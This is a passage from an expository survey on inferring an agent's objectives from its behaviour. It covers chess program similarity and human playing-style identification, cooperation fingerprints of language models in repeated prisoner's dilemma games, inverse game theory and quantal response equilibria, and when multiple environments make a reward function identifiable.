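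Onno Garms's program, Onno, agreed with Fruit on 67.8% of moves, much more often than Rybka did. Garms told Hair that he had studied Fruit's source code and then written a new program from scratch, with many similar algorithms but no copied code. If this is right, two programs can have very similar styles because they share ideas, and comparing their moves cannot show whether code was copied too.

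The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the world championship, disqualified Rybka in June 2011 after an investigation. The ICGA's originality rule, quoted by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, gave "playing nearly all moves the same" as an example of how to recognise a close derivative. Rybka and Fruit were far from this, disagreeing on 43% of moves in Hair's test. Watkins writes in *Quantifying Evaluation Features* that the main evidence on originality was instead a nearly exact match in the features the two programs used to evaluate positions. The ICGA has since rewritten its rule so that the tournament director can test a program for similarity, have experts read its code, or both.

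A program's consistency also affects these comparisons. In one user's test in the forum thread *Similarity Detector Available*, Houdini 1.5 agreed with Houdini 1.51 on only 67.8% of moves and with a different program, IvanHoe, on 62.3%. Norm Pollock suggested to Hair that a study should run every program twice and consider excluding any that repeated fewer than 95% of its moves. Hair replied that clearing a program's memory between positions had made his results more precise without overturning them.

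### Recognising people by their moves

People don't play the same 8,238 positions on request, so researchers must identify them from regularities across different games. They call this behavioural stylometry, after the study of authors' writing styles. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network for the task on 63.7 million online chess games. The network receives the board before and after each of a player's moves and summarises each game as a vector of 512 numbers. Training brings the vectors of games by the same player closer together and pushes those of different players apart. A player's vector is the average over their games. The researchers identify someone from 100 anonymous games by averaging those games' vectors and finding the known player whose vector points in the most similar direction.

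The table shows how often this method picked the right person. The baseline uses only the player's first five moves in the part of the game it receives.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves used | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 2,844 | Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| Amateurs | 2,844 | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| High-ranked players | 2,157 | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

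Memorised openings account for much of the 98%. Without them, the network still identified 86% of the amateurs, so players also have recognisable habits in positions they have not memorised. These habits reflect more than playing strength, because the network did even better, at 93%, when all the candidates had similar ratings.

In one check, the researchers split each player's games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn and those that opened with the queen's pawn. On average, one person's two sets of games were as far apart in style as the games of two different people. Each player presumably wanted to win in both sets, so a large difference in style is not evidence of a large difference in aims.

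Later systems work on a larger scale or with less data. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) identified chess players from a pool of 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy, given 100 games. They also identified players of the car-football video game Rocket League from a pool of 2,000 with 86.7% accuracy. Their method trains one network to predict every player's moves and gives each player a short "style vector" that determines how the network combines a shared set of skills. Because the network can also play, the researchers can mix two players' vectors to produce a new style, or shift a vector towards a trait shared by a group of players. Maia4All, introduced in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), can adapt to a new chess player from as few as 20 games by starting from similar players it has already modelled.

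Top players seem harder to tell apart (31% in the table). McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained that network only on amateurs, which may explain part of the drop. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which describes chess models that imitate individual grandmasters, warns that this kind of stylometry breaks down under the conditions its own models face.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, had more success with 16 leading players of the twentieth century. They plotted every move on a map that places similar changes to the board close together, then compared how often each player's moves fell in each region. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, two samples of the same player's games differed by at most 0.069, while samples from different players differed by at least 0.101. Some of the difference between players may reflect when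 they competed, since players of the same era tended to resemble each other.

The same experiment shows how much a judgement of style depends on the measure. A model tuned to imitate each champion predicted 45.5% of their moves, and adding a search for better moves reduced this to 26.3%. But the search also brought the model's overall distribution of moves closer to the champion's, reducing the distance between them from 0.141 to 0.101. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that some of this improvement may come from search and their map smoothing the distribution.

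### What it means to prove that style is identifiable

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove that playing style is identifiable, but under their definition of style, this does not prove that games reveal a player's aims. They represent a game as a path through four quantities: the time, the difficulty of the position, the quality of the move, and a running count of moves that match a chess engine's first choice. They define a player's style as the probability distribution over such paths.

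Each path has a signature, a sequence of numbers built from integrals along the path. The first numbers give the total change in each quantity, and later ones describe how the quantities change in relation to one another. By Turk and Polson's Proposition 3, players with different distributions of paths have different average signatures, as long as no path exactly retraces its own steps and the signatures are suitably scaled. An observer with unlimited games could therefore distinguish any two styles.

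One of these numbers, the Lévy area, shows what the signature adds to a simple average. If c is the difficulty of each position and q is the quality of each move, the area is

A = ½ Σ (c_{t−1}q_t − c_t q_{t−1})

Suppose a player faces three positions with difficulties 0, 1 and 0, and makes one good move (quality 1) and two poor ones (quality 0). The average quality is 1/3 whichever move is the good one. But the area is −½ if the good move comes first, 0 if it comes second, in the hard position, and ½ if it comes last.

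Turk and Polson use this to look for cheats who consult an engine when the game becomes difficult. They simulated cheats whose good moves tended to follow hard positions, but who matched the engine's moves about as often as honest players do. Over matches of up to 60 games, their test caught 98% of the blatant cheats, half of them within 14 games. It caught 46% of the moderate cheats and almost none of the subtle ones, and raised no false alarms in 400 honest matches. The simulated cheats differed from honest players in exactly the pattern the test measures, so the results don't show how well it would catch real ones.

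A player who starts consulting an engine still wants to win, so the test detects a change in how the player finds moves, not in the player's objective. Style can be very useful for detecting such changes, because an observer who notices one knows not to rely on what the agent's earlier games suggested about it.

The proof does not cover rewards. In games of Nim from (3,4,5), a perfect player who wants the last counter and a perfect rule-follower have the same style, however many games the observer sees. Turk and Polson's paths record how good each move was but not which move it was, so they lose some of what a choice between equally good moves could reveal about the objective. They also measure quality with an engine that plays to win, so a father secretly trying to lose to his daughter would simply appear to have a weak and erratic style.

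### Language models in repeated games

All the chess programs shared an objective, and most of the people probably did too. Language models are a harder case because nobody programmed a specific objective into them, so differences in their style might reflect different objectives. Researchers have looked for such differences in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but it may provoke retaliation later.

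In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against each other and classic strategies. They told each model the probability that the game would end after each round. To describe a model's "strategic fingerprint", they calculated how often it cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

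| Model | Chance of ending after each round | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 100% | 16.7% | never arose | never arose |
| Gemini | 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini | 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
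| Gemini | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, mostly against other models | 10% | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Anthropic, mostly against other models | 10% | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini, mostly against other models | 10% | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The models had clearly different styles. Gemini rarely forgave a defection, while Anthropic's Claude usually did. Yet every model had received the same prompt, which told it to maximise its total score, so the differences came from the models themselves.

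A fixed objective can also produce very different fingerprints as conditions change. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average and always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is better when δ is more than ½. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5⅓. These figures ignore the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds. A player who only wants points should therefore cooperate with this opponent when games are likely to be long and defect when they are likely to be short.

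Gemini's play fits that description. It cooperated in 85% of rounds when the chance of the game ending was 10%, and in 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's model cooperated more as that chance rose, going from 88% to 96%. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may have wanted points and misjudged how to get them. Either interpretation fits one of the model's explanations, in which it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game continued. The scores don't settle which is right, because the two models earned almost the same number of points per round in that tournament, 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for OpenAI's model.

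Forgiveness also depends on the opponents. With the same instruction and the same chance of the game ending, OpenAI's model forgave 15.5% of defections when it played mostly against classic strategies and 47.3% when it played mostly against other language models. Some percentages also come from very few decisions, such as the 16.7% for OpenAI's model in the shortest games, which is one act of forgiveness in six.

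Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models in 38 games. The models played similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models knew that these games would last exactly ten rounds. The last round is especially informative because a player who cooperates only to encourage future cooperation has no reason to cooperate then, while a player who values cooperation itself still does.

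Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated in most first rounds and usually returned an opponent's cooperation. In the last round, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. Claude's last-round defections are also ambiguous, because it cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections and many of its own may have been retaliation.

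The last round distinguishes the two explanations better than the overall cooperation rate does, much like the position (1,3) in Nim, but the result still depends on what the observer assumes about the model's reasoning. Affonso planned to test how the models responded to different stated goals but did not do so on a large scale. The newest models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

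Affonso also found large changes between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Someone who had recorded the earlier model's fingerprint would quickly notice that the agent had changed. But the cooperation rates alone wouldn't show whether the new model had a different objective or a different way of pursuing the same one.

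## What changes when the payoffs of both players are unknown?

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the researchers chose the scores, so they knew what each result was worth to each player. In the Nim examples, B was assumed either to move at random or to want the opposite of what A wanted. An observer of two unfamiliar players may know neither player's objective. The value of a move depends on how the other player will respond, which depends on that player's own payoffs, so the observer has to infer both sets of payoffs together.

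Suppose A wants the last counter in a game of Nim starting from (3,4,5). B may be a rival who also wants it, or a partner who wants A to have it. We can't tell which from B's moves, because if A plays perfectly, A will take the last counter whatever B does.

A's moves provide more evidence about B. Against a rival, A has only one good move at each of its three turns. With a reliable partner, A could make any of the twelve opening moves, any of the seven moves at (1,4,2) and three of the four at (1,3), because the partner could always let A take the last counter. If A breaks ties at random, it would choose its three recorded moves with such a partner with probability 1/12 × 1/7 × 1/3, or 1 in 252. The record therefore favours a rival over a partner by 252 to 1, assuming A knows what B wants.

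### Why equilibrium can require ties

Nim players take turns and can see the whole position. When players move at the same time, a predictable player may be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, Row and Column each secretly choose heads or tails. Row wants the choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. In the version below, x is Row's payoff when both choose heads. The ordinary game has x = 1.

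| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | Row x, Column −1 | Row −1, Column 1 |
| Row plays tails | Row −1, Column 1 | Row 1, Column −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If each player here always made the same choice, one of them would want to switch. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players randomise.

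A player in equilibrium randomises only among moves that are equally good for it. If heads were even slightly better for Row, Row would always play heads. Each player's probabilities must therefore make the *other* player indifferent. Let p be the probability that Row plays heads and q the probability that Column does. Column expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, which are equal when p = 1/2. Row expects xq − (1 − q) from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal when

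q = 2/(x + 3)

If x, Row's payoff for matching on heads, rises from 1 to 7, Row still plays heads half the time, but q, the probability that Column plays heads, falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Only Row's payoff has changed, but an observer who studied each player separately would conclude that nothing had changed for Row and that Column had developed a dislike of heads. An observer who knew every payoff except x could calculate it from Column's choices, since x = 2/q − 3.

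### Payoffs that fit an equilibrium

Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs from behaviour that the observer assumes to be an equilibrium. The feasible payoff set contains every pair of payoff tables, one for each player, under which the observed policies are an equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test for membership. All moves a player uses must earn the same against the opponent's policy, and no unused move may earn more. A table of zeros always passes, so an indifferent player fits any equilibrium, just as the zero reward fits any single-agent policy.

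Suppose that Row and Column both play heads half the time. Call Row's payoffs a and b for playing heads against heads and tails, and c and d for playing tails against heads and tails. The only condition on them is a + b = c + d. This holds if Row wins 1 by matching and loses 1 otherwise, and it still holds if those payoffs are reversed, so that Row wants the choices to differ. Column's payoffs must meet an equivalent condition, which is independent of Row's. The behaviour therefore fits two rivals, one trying to match and the other trying to differ, but it also fits two partners who both want to match and have no way to agree on a side.

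Players' choices can be just as ambiguous when they never vary. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide whether to pursue a stag or a hare. An observer who sees both hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other kept hunting stag. This is true in all four games below. The first three use payoffs from the paper, and the fourth is a purely competitive game. Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff and then the second's.

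| Game | Both hunt stag | Only the first hunts stag | Only the second hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag is always better | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Hunting hare together is a disaster | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |
| One hunter's gain is the other's loss | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

So the record doesn't show whether the hunters are cooperating or competing. The difference would matter if one of them could hunt only hare, because the other should then switch to hare in the stag hunt but keep hunting stag in the other three games.

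Games also have a source of ambiguity that single-agent problems lack. All optimal policies for one agent are equally good for it, but a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the stag hunt, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hare, which earns each of them 1 instead of 3. Even an observer who knew the payoffs couldn't be sure which equilibrium the hunters would play. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only payoffs that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would exclude many misleading candidates. However, finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, and an observer usually sees only one.

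*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies special cases, including auctions, in which its method can recover the payoffs uniquely. In other games, an observer can at least measure how ambiguous the payoffs are. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) gives an efficient way to calculate the greatest distance between any two games that fit the observations. Its method can also check whether any zero-sum game fits, meaning one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. If none fits, the observer can rule out pure competition, but if one does, as in the stag hunt, cooperation remains possible.

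### How much play the observer needs to see

The feasible set depends on the players' exact policies, which an observer must estimate from a limited number of games. Barbara and colleagues prove that rarely used moves can make the feasible set impossible to estimate. If Row never plays heads, heads may be much worse for Row than tails, but if Row plays it even once in a million games, the two must be equally good. For any fixed number of games, Row could play heads so rarely that an observer couldn't distinguish this from never playing it, even though the two feasible sets are far apart.

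The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that players use each of their moves with at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, the observer needs about 300 games to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular move that a player uses. Estimating the frequencies takes additional games, in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the payoffs, so halving the error takes about four times as many of them.

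Another option is to assume that the players are only close to equilibrium. In an α-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α on average by changing policy. Suppose that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so no mistake can cost more than 2. A player who makes the worst possible mistake 5% of the time loses 0.1 on average, which is allowed if α is 0.2. A rare move then says little about the payoffs, and it matters less whether the observer happens to see it. For small ε, the number of games needed in the worst case is proportional to

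(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

where n is the number of moves available to each player and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Barbara and colleagues prove that their method achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The observer pays for a stricter assumption about the players, because halving α doubles the number of games.

These results concern how accurately an observer can estimate the feasible set. They don't make the set smaller, so it still contains the table of zeros after any number of games.

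### What noise adds

The economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 as a model of players who make mistakes. In its most common form, each player is Boltzmann-rational and responds to the other's actual policy, mistakes included. For the matching pennies game above, this gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = β[(x + 3)q − 2]

log(q/(1 − q)) = β(2 − 4p)

The expressions on the right are β times the difference in expected payoff between heads and tails, first for Row and then for Column. The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium.

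| x | Row plays heads, Nash | Column plays heads, Nash | Row plays heads, QRE with β = 1 | Column plays heads, QRE with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 20% | 72% | 29% |

Noisy players respond to their own payoffs as well as the opponent's. When x rises to 7, Row plays heads more often, which Nash equilibrium does not predict. Some evidence suggests that people behave more like the noisy players. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) cite work by Goeree and colleagues and by Camerer to support the view that QRE often fits human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does.

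QRE also simplifies the observer's task. Calculating p and q from the payoffs is hard because each depends on the other. But an observer who has measured p and q can put them into the equations, leaving only the payoffs unknown. The equations are linear in the payoffs, so the observer can solve them with ordinary algebra. With p = 0.72, q = 0.29 and β = 1, Row's equation gives x = 7, apart from rounding.

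There are usually more unknowns than equations. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which one player has m moves and the other has n. Each player's frequencies give one equation for every move after the first, so there are m + n − 2 equations in total. The payoff table has mn entries. A game with six moves on each side therefore has 10 equations and 36 unknown payoffs.

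Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. In a pricing game, for instance, the features might be profit and market share, and the observer would need to infer only the weight of each. They prove that the weights have a unique solution if and only if a rank condition holds, namely that d of the equations are independent.

A zero-sum version of matching pennies shows how the condition can fail. Suppose that Column pays Row s when both play heads, t when both play tails, and nothing otherwise. The two equations are

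β[sq − t(1 − q)] = log(p/(1 − p))

β[t(1 − p) − sp] = log(q/(1 − q))

If s is 2, t is 1 and β is 1, Row plays heads 52% of the time and Column 36%, and no other values of s and t produce those frequencies. But if s and t are equal, both players choose heads half the time, and both equations reduce to s = t. The observer learns that the prizes are equal, but can't tell whether they are 0, 1 or 1,000.

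### Right predictions from wrong payoffs

Liao and colleagues tested their method on simulated players, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations and repeating each test 100 times. In one game, one player had four moves and the other had six, and two unknown weights determined the payoffs. The rank condition held, and the estimated weights and payoffs approached the true ones as the data increased. In another game, each player had six moves, and there were six unknown weights. Fewer than six of the ten equations were independent, and the estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones. The equilibrium calculated from them still approached the players' actual behaviour.

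Accurate predictions in the original game show only that the inferred payoffs belong to the feasible set. An observer could easily misread the second result as confirmation that these payoffs are the true ones. To test that, the observer needs a situation in which other payoffs in the set would lead to different play.

Games with several stages are harder because the value of an early move includes the value of what follows. Liao and colleagues show that the reward at one stage is unique only if the rank condition holds at that stage and every later one. They also simulated a game with six stages and four possible positions. When they increased the sample from 10,000 to 100,000, the average error in the predicted policies fell by 66%, but the error in the rewards fell by only 41%.

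The equations are less informative when the game may not be zero-sum. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in this case the equations determine only the average payoff of each move against the opponent's current policy, up to the usual ambiguities of the single-agent case. An observer can learn how good heads is for Row when Column plays heads 29% of the time, but not how much of that value comes from each of Column's moves.

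Extra assumptions can narrow down the possible payoffs. In their noisy stag hunt, where one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that both hunters have the same payoffs and that the observer knows how noisy each hunter is. The observer can then use the two equations to work out that stag is better by about 3 if the other hunter chooses stag, and that hare is better by about 1 if the other chooses hare. The absolute payoffs remain unknown, but these differences rule out the other three games in the table.

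Noise doesn't help determine whether the two players who choose heads half the time are rivals or partners. Both logarithms are zero, so Row's payoffs again have to satisfy only a + b = c + d, and Column's satisfy a similar condition.

Freihaut and Ramponi also use noise to ensure that the game has only one equilibrium, but this works only if there is enough noise. If two partners each choose heads or tails, and both win 1 when they match and lose 1 otherwise, they have a single noisy equilibrium only when β is at most 1. When β is larger, their choices are less noisy and they can also settle on mostly heads or mostly tails, and the payoffs alone don't determine which.

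### When the amount of noise is unknown

These calculations assume that the observer knows β. Without it, the equations give only β times the payoffs, as with a single noisy player.

Virk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the overall size of the feature weights is known. They prove that in zero-sum games where both players are equally noisy, the observer can then recover the weights and the amount of noise if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose all their moves equally often. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is still right. An observer could therefore learn that a firm values profit twice as much as market share without knowing how much it values either.

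Knowing one player's payoffs can also supply the missing scale. In matching pennies with x unknown, Column's payoffs are still 1 and −1, so Column's equation gives

β = log(q/(1 − q)) / (2 − 4p)

With the frequencies for x = 7, this gives β = 1, and the observer can then find x from Row's equation. The method works only if Row and Column are equally noisy. It also fails at x = 1, where both sides of Column's equation are zero and any β fits.

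### Payoffs that are accurate enough to act on

An observer who plans to play against an agent may not need its exact payoffs. Wildlife rangers, for example, want to know where poachers will go if patrols change. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) ask when an inferred reward is good enough for planning against the agent, a property they call strategic identifiability.

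They study games with a leader, who commits to a policy, and a noisy follower, who responds to it. Let J(μ) be the leader's average payoff from committing to policy μ, after the real follower has responded. The leader infers the follower's reward and calculates the policy μ̂ that would be best if the inference were right. The cost of any error is

max J(μ) − J(μ̂)

The inferred reward is good enough if the leader loses little by planning with it. Errors that don't change the leader's best policy cause no loss, much as the ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing perfect play is harmless to someone who only wants to copy that play.

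Suppose Row is the leader and wins 1 if the players' choices match, but loses 1 if they differ. Column plays for the same stakes, with β = 1, but may want either to match or to differ. As long as Row plays heads half the time, both kinds of Column also play heads half the time, so Row can't learn which kind it faces from any number of games. But Row's best policy depends on Column's kind. If Row commits to heads, a Column who wants to match plays heads 88% of the time, and Row earns 0.76 on average. A Column who wants to differ plays heads only 12% of the time, and Row loses 0.76 on average, though it could have broken even by continuing to randomise. Any single policy earns Row at least 0.38 less than the best possible result against one of the two kinds.

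Bergerault and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any level of noise, there are games in which no fixed leader policy reveals enough about the follower. Even with unlimited observations, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's cost is below a certain positive amount.

In the example, Row can solve the problem by committing to heads for a few rounds and watching how Column responds. Bergerault and colleagues have the leader choose a series of policies that should give information about the follower's reward. After K observations, the expected loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, which is close to the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. The guarantee holds only after an initial period of exploration, which can be very long if the follower makes few mistakes or has large payoffs.

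They also simulated rangers and poachers on an anti-poaching benchmark, running each method 50 times. Their method roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including some that had the advantage of observing equilibrium play from the start. The theory covers games in which each player makes a single choice per round and the follower's noise level is known. Choosing informative policies in games with a sequence of positions, such as Nim, remains an open problem.

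An observer who can't take part in the game may still be able to watch the same agent with different partners. Three agents who play a two-player game in pairs can give the observer up to three equilibria. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies this idea to noisy agents who may care about one another's rewards. Even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is, watching them in only one group leaves their own rewards ambiguous. Watching each agent in two groups can determine those rewards up to a constant, if its partners' behaviour makes the consequences of its moves differ enough between the groups.

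## Which collections of environments pin the objective down?

Watching an agent in a second environment helps because two environments seldom leave the same set of rewards possible. From the agent's policy π in each environment E, the observer can work out a feasible set K(E, π) of reward functions. If the agent has the same objective throughout, its reward function lies in the intersection of these sets. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze, but an example with only three places is enough to show it.

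Suppose that places S, Y and X stand in a row. On each turn the agent stays put or walks to a neighbouring place, then collects the reward for the place it is in. The reward is 0 at S, r at Y and 1 at X, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent always walks to X and stays there. An agent that likes only X (r = 0) and an agent that likes Y half as much as X (r = 0.5) both walk straight through Y, because Y is on the way. Any r from −9 to 1 fits this behaviour. The agent would stop at Y if r were above 1, and would never leave S if r were below −9.

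Now change the environment. From S, the agent can either go to Y and remain there for good, or try a door to X, where it would also remain. The door opens with probability p, and if it stays shut the agent is still at S and can choose again. Going to Y is worth 10r. Trying the door until it opens is worth

p / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))]

which is about 3.4 if the door opens 5% of the time. The agent that likes only X keeps trying the door, and the agent with r = 0.5 goes to Y. The table follows the second agent.

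| Environment | What the agent does | Values of r that fit | Values left so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three places in a row | Walks to X | −9 to 1 | −9 to 1 |
| Door opens 5% of the time | Goes to Y | At least 0.345 | 0.345 to 1 |
| Door opens 10% of the time | Tries the door | At most 0.526 | 0.345 to 0.526 |

A door that opened 60% of the time would have been a poor choice, because an agent with any r below 0.94 would try it. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that combining two sources of data leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, if each distinguishes some pair of rewards that the other doesn't. Sometimes one environment reveals more than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first.

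### An experimenter who can change everything

Experiments can't rule out a constant reward, or detect a change in the reward's scale or a constant added to it. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can place the agent in any environment can remove all other ambiguity, as long as the agent plays perfectly and its rewards depend only on the position it arrives in.

The proof is a procedure in which the experimenter sorts the positions into pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current position forever or switch to the other member of the pair. Each choice shows that the agent likes the chosen position at least as much as the other. The experimenter repeats this with the winners to find the best position, and uses a similar knockout to find the worst. In every other position, the agent then chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst position with probability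 α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α after each choice, the experimenter can find the gamble that the agent likes exactly as much as staying, which gives the position's reward on a scale from worst to best.

Each experiment tests many positions at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. For the 119 positions of Nim from (3,4,5), seven experiments would find the best position, seven more would find the worst, and another seven would locate all the remaining rewards to within 1% of the scale.

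But in these experiments counters would have to return to the table, and a move at (1,3) might lead to (3,4,5). An agent that wants to win at Nim may have no settled preferences in such a game. The intersection argument works only if the reward for each position stays the same while the rest of the environment changes, and that assumption becomes less safe as the experiments move further from ordinary Nim.

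### Adding a known payment

Another way to vary the task is to change a known part of the agent's reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into θ, which a person brings to every task, and R, which is specific to the task and known to the observer. In their driving example, R rewards parking the car and θ includes courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

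They prove that two candidates for θ produce the same optimal policies in all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. The known payment serves as a unit of measurement, which removes the ambiguity of scale. To see why only the constant remains ambiguous, suppose that θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and set the task's reward to −θ′. A person with θ′ is then indifferent between all positions, while a person with θ still prefers some to others, so the observer can build a task that offers a choice between two positions that the person with θ values differently.

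In Nim, an observer could offer A a payment b for leaving a single counter at (1,3). If A wants the last counter, leaving (1) loses the game, so A will accept only if b is worth at least as much as winning. By raising b until A accepts, the observer can measure how much A values winning, which A's perfect play could never reveal.

If the observer can choose the payments, one suitable environment is enough. In one such environment, the agent chooses in each position between staying there and moving to a reference position worth 0. If every θ lies between −1 and 1, seven rounds of payments locate all of them to within 0.01, however many positions there are.

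The guarantee disappears when somebody else sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that proposes a policy for each task and sees the person's own choice only when the proposal is noticeably bad. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the number of bad proposals is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the loss that counts as noticeable. But the learner can stop making mistakes without finding θ. If the same task came up every day, it could copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about θ.

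### Two environments for a noisy player

For an entropy-regularised player, whose choices vary with the size of the reward, two environments can be enough without any payments. Cao and colleagues showed that such a player's policy in one environment leaves one free number per position, its value v(s). A second policy, from an environment with a different discount factor or different consequences, has its own unknown values, but the reward behind it is the same. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives, for every position s and move a,

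λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

With n positions and k moves in each, a pair of environments gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equations determine these values up to a constant. The reward is then also determined up to a constant.

Observing a second policy, from an agent with a different discount factor, can separate a move's immediate reward from the value of what follows. Suppose that λ is 1 and that an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) chooses move a over move b by 73% to 27%. Move a must then give about 1 unit more immediate reward than move b. If an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.9 chooses each move half the time, the position after b must be worth about 1/0.9 = 1.1 units more than the position after a. The observer needs both agents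 because the first agent's choices depend only on immediate reward, while the second's also depend on the value of what follows.

The definition of value-distinguishing is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent test on a matrix. For each move a, write the block

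( I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ )

where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of where a leads in each environment, and stack the blocks for all moves. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns. Since the matrix contains only rules and discount factors, an observer can run the test before watching anyone play. The same approach extends to three or more environments.

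Most randomly chosen pairs of environments seem to meet the theorem's rank condition. In 100 random examples with 18 positions and five moves, the rank was always 35, the value the theorem requires. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares from two agents whose moves took them to unintended squares at different rates.

Passing the test by a small margin is of little practical use, because small errors in the policies can then cause large errors in the reward. The rank is also sensitive to errors in the observer's tables of the rules. The matrix's second-smallest singular value measures how close it is to failing the test. If the tables may be off by ε, Rolland and colleagues require this value to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With k = 4 moves, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered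 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with the angles between the sets of rewards that each environment leaves open. If the angles are large enough, a reward learned from two environments gives good behaviour in any other.

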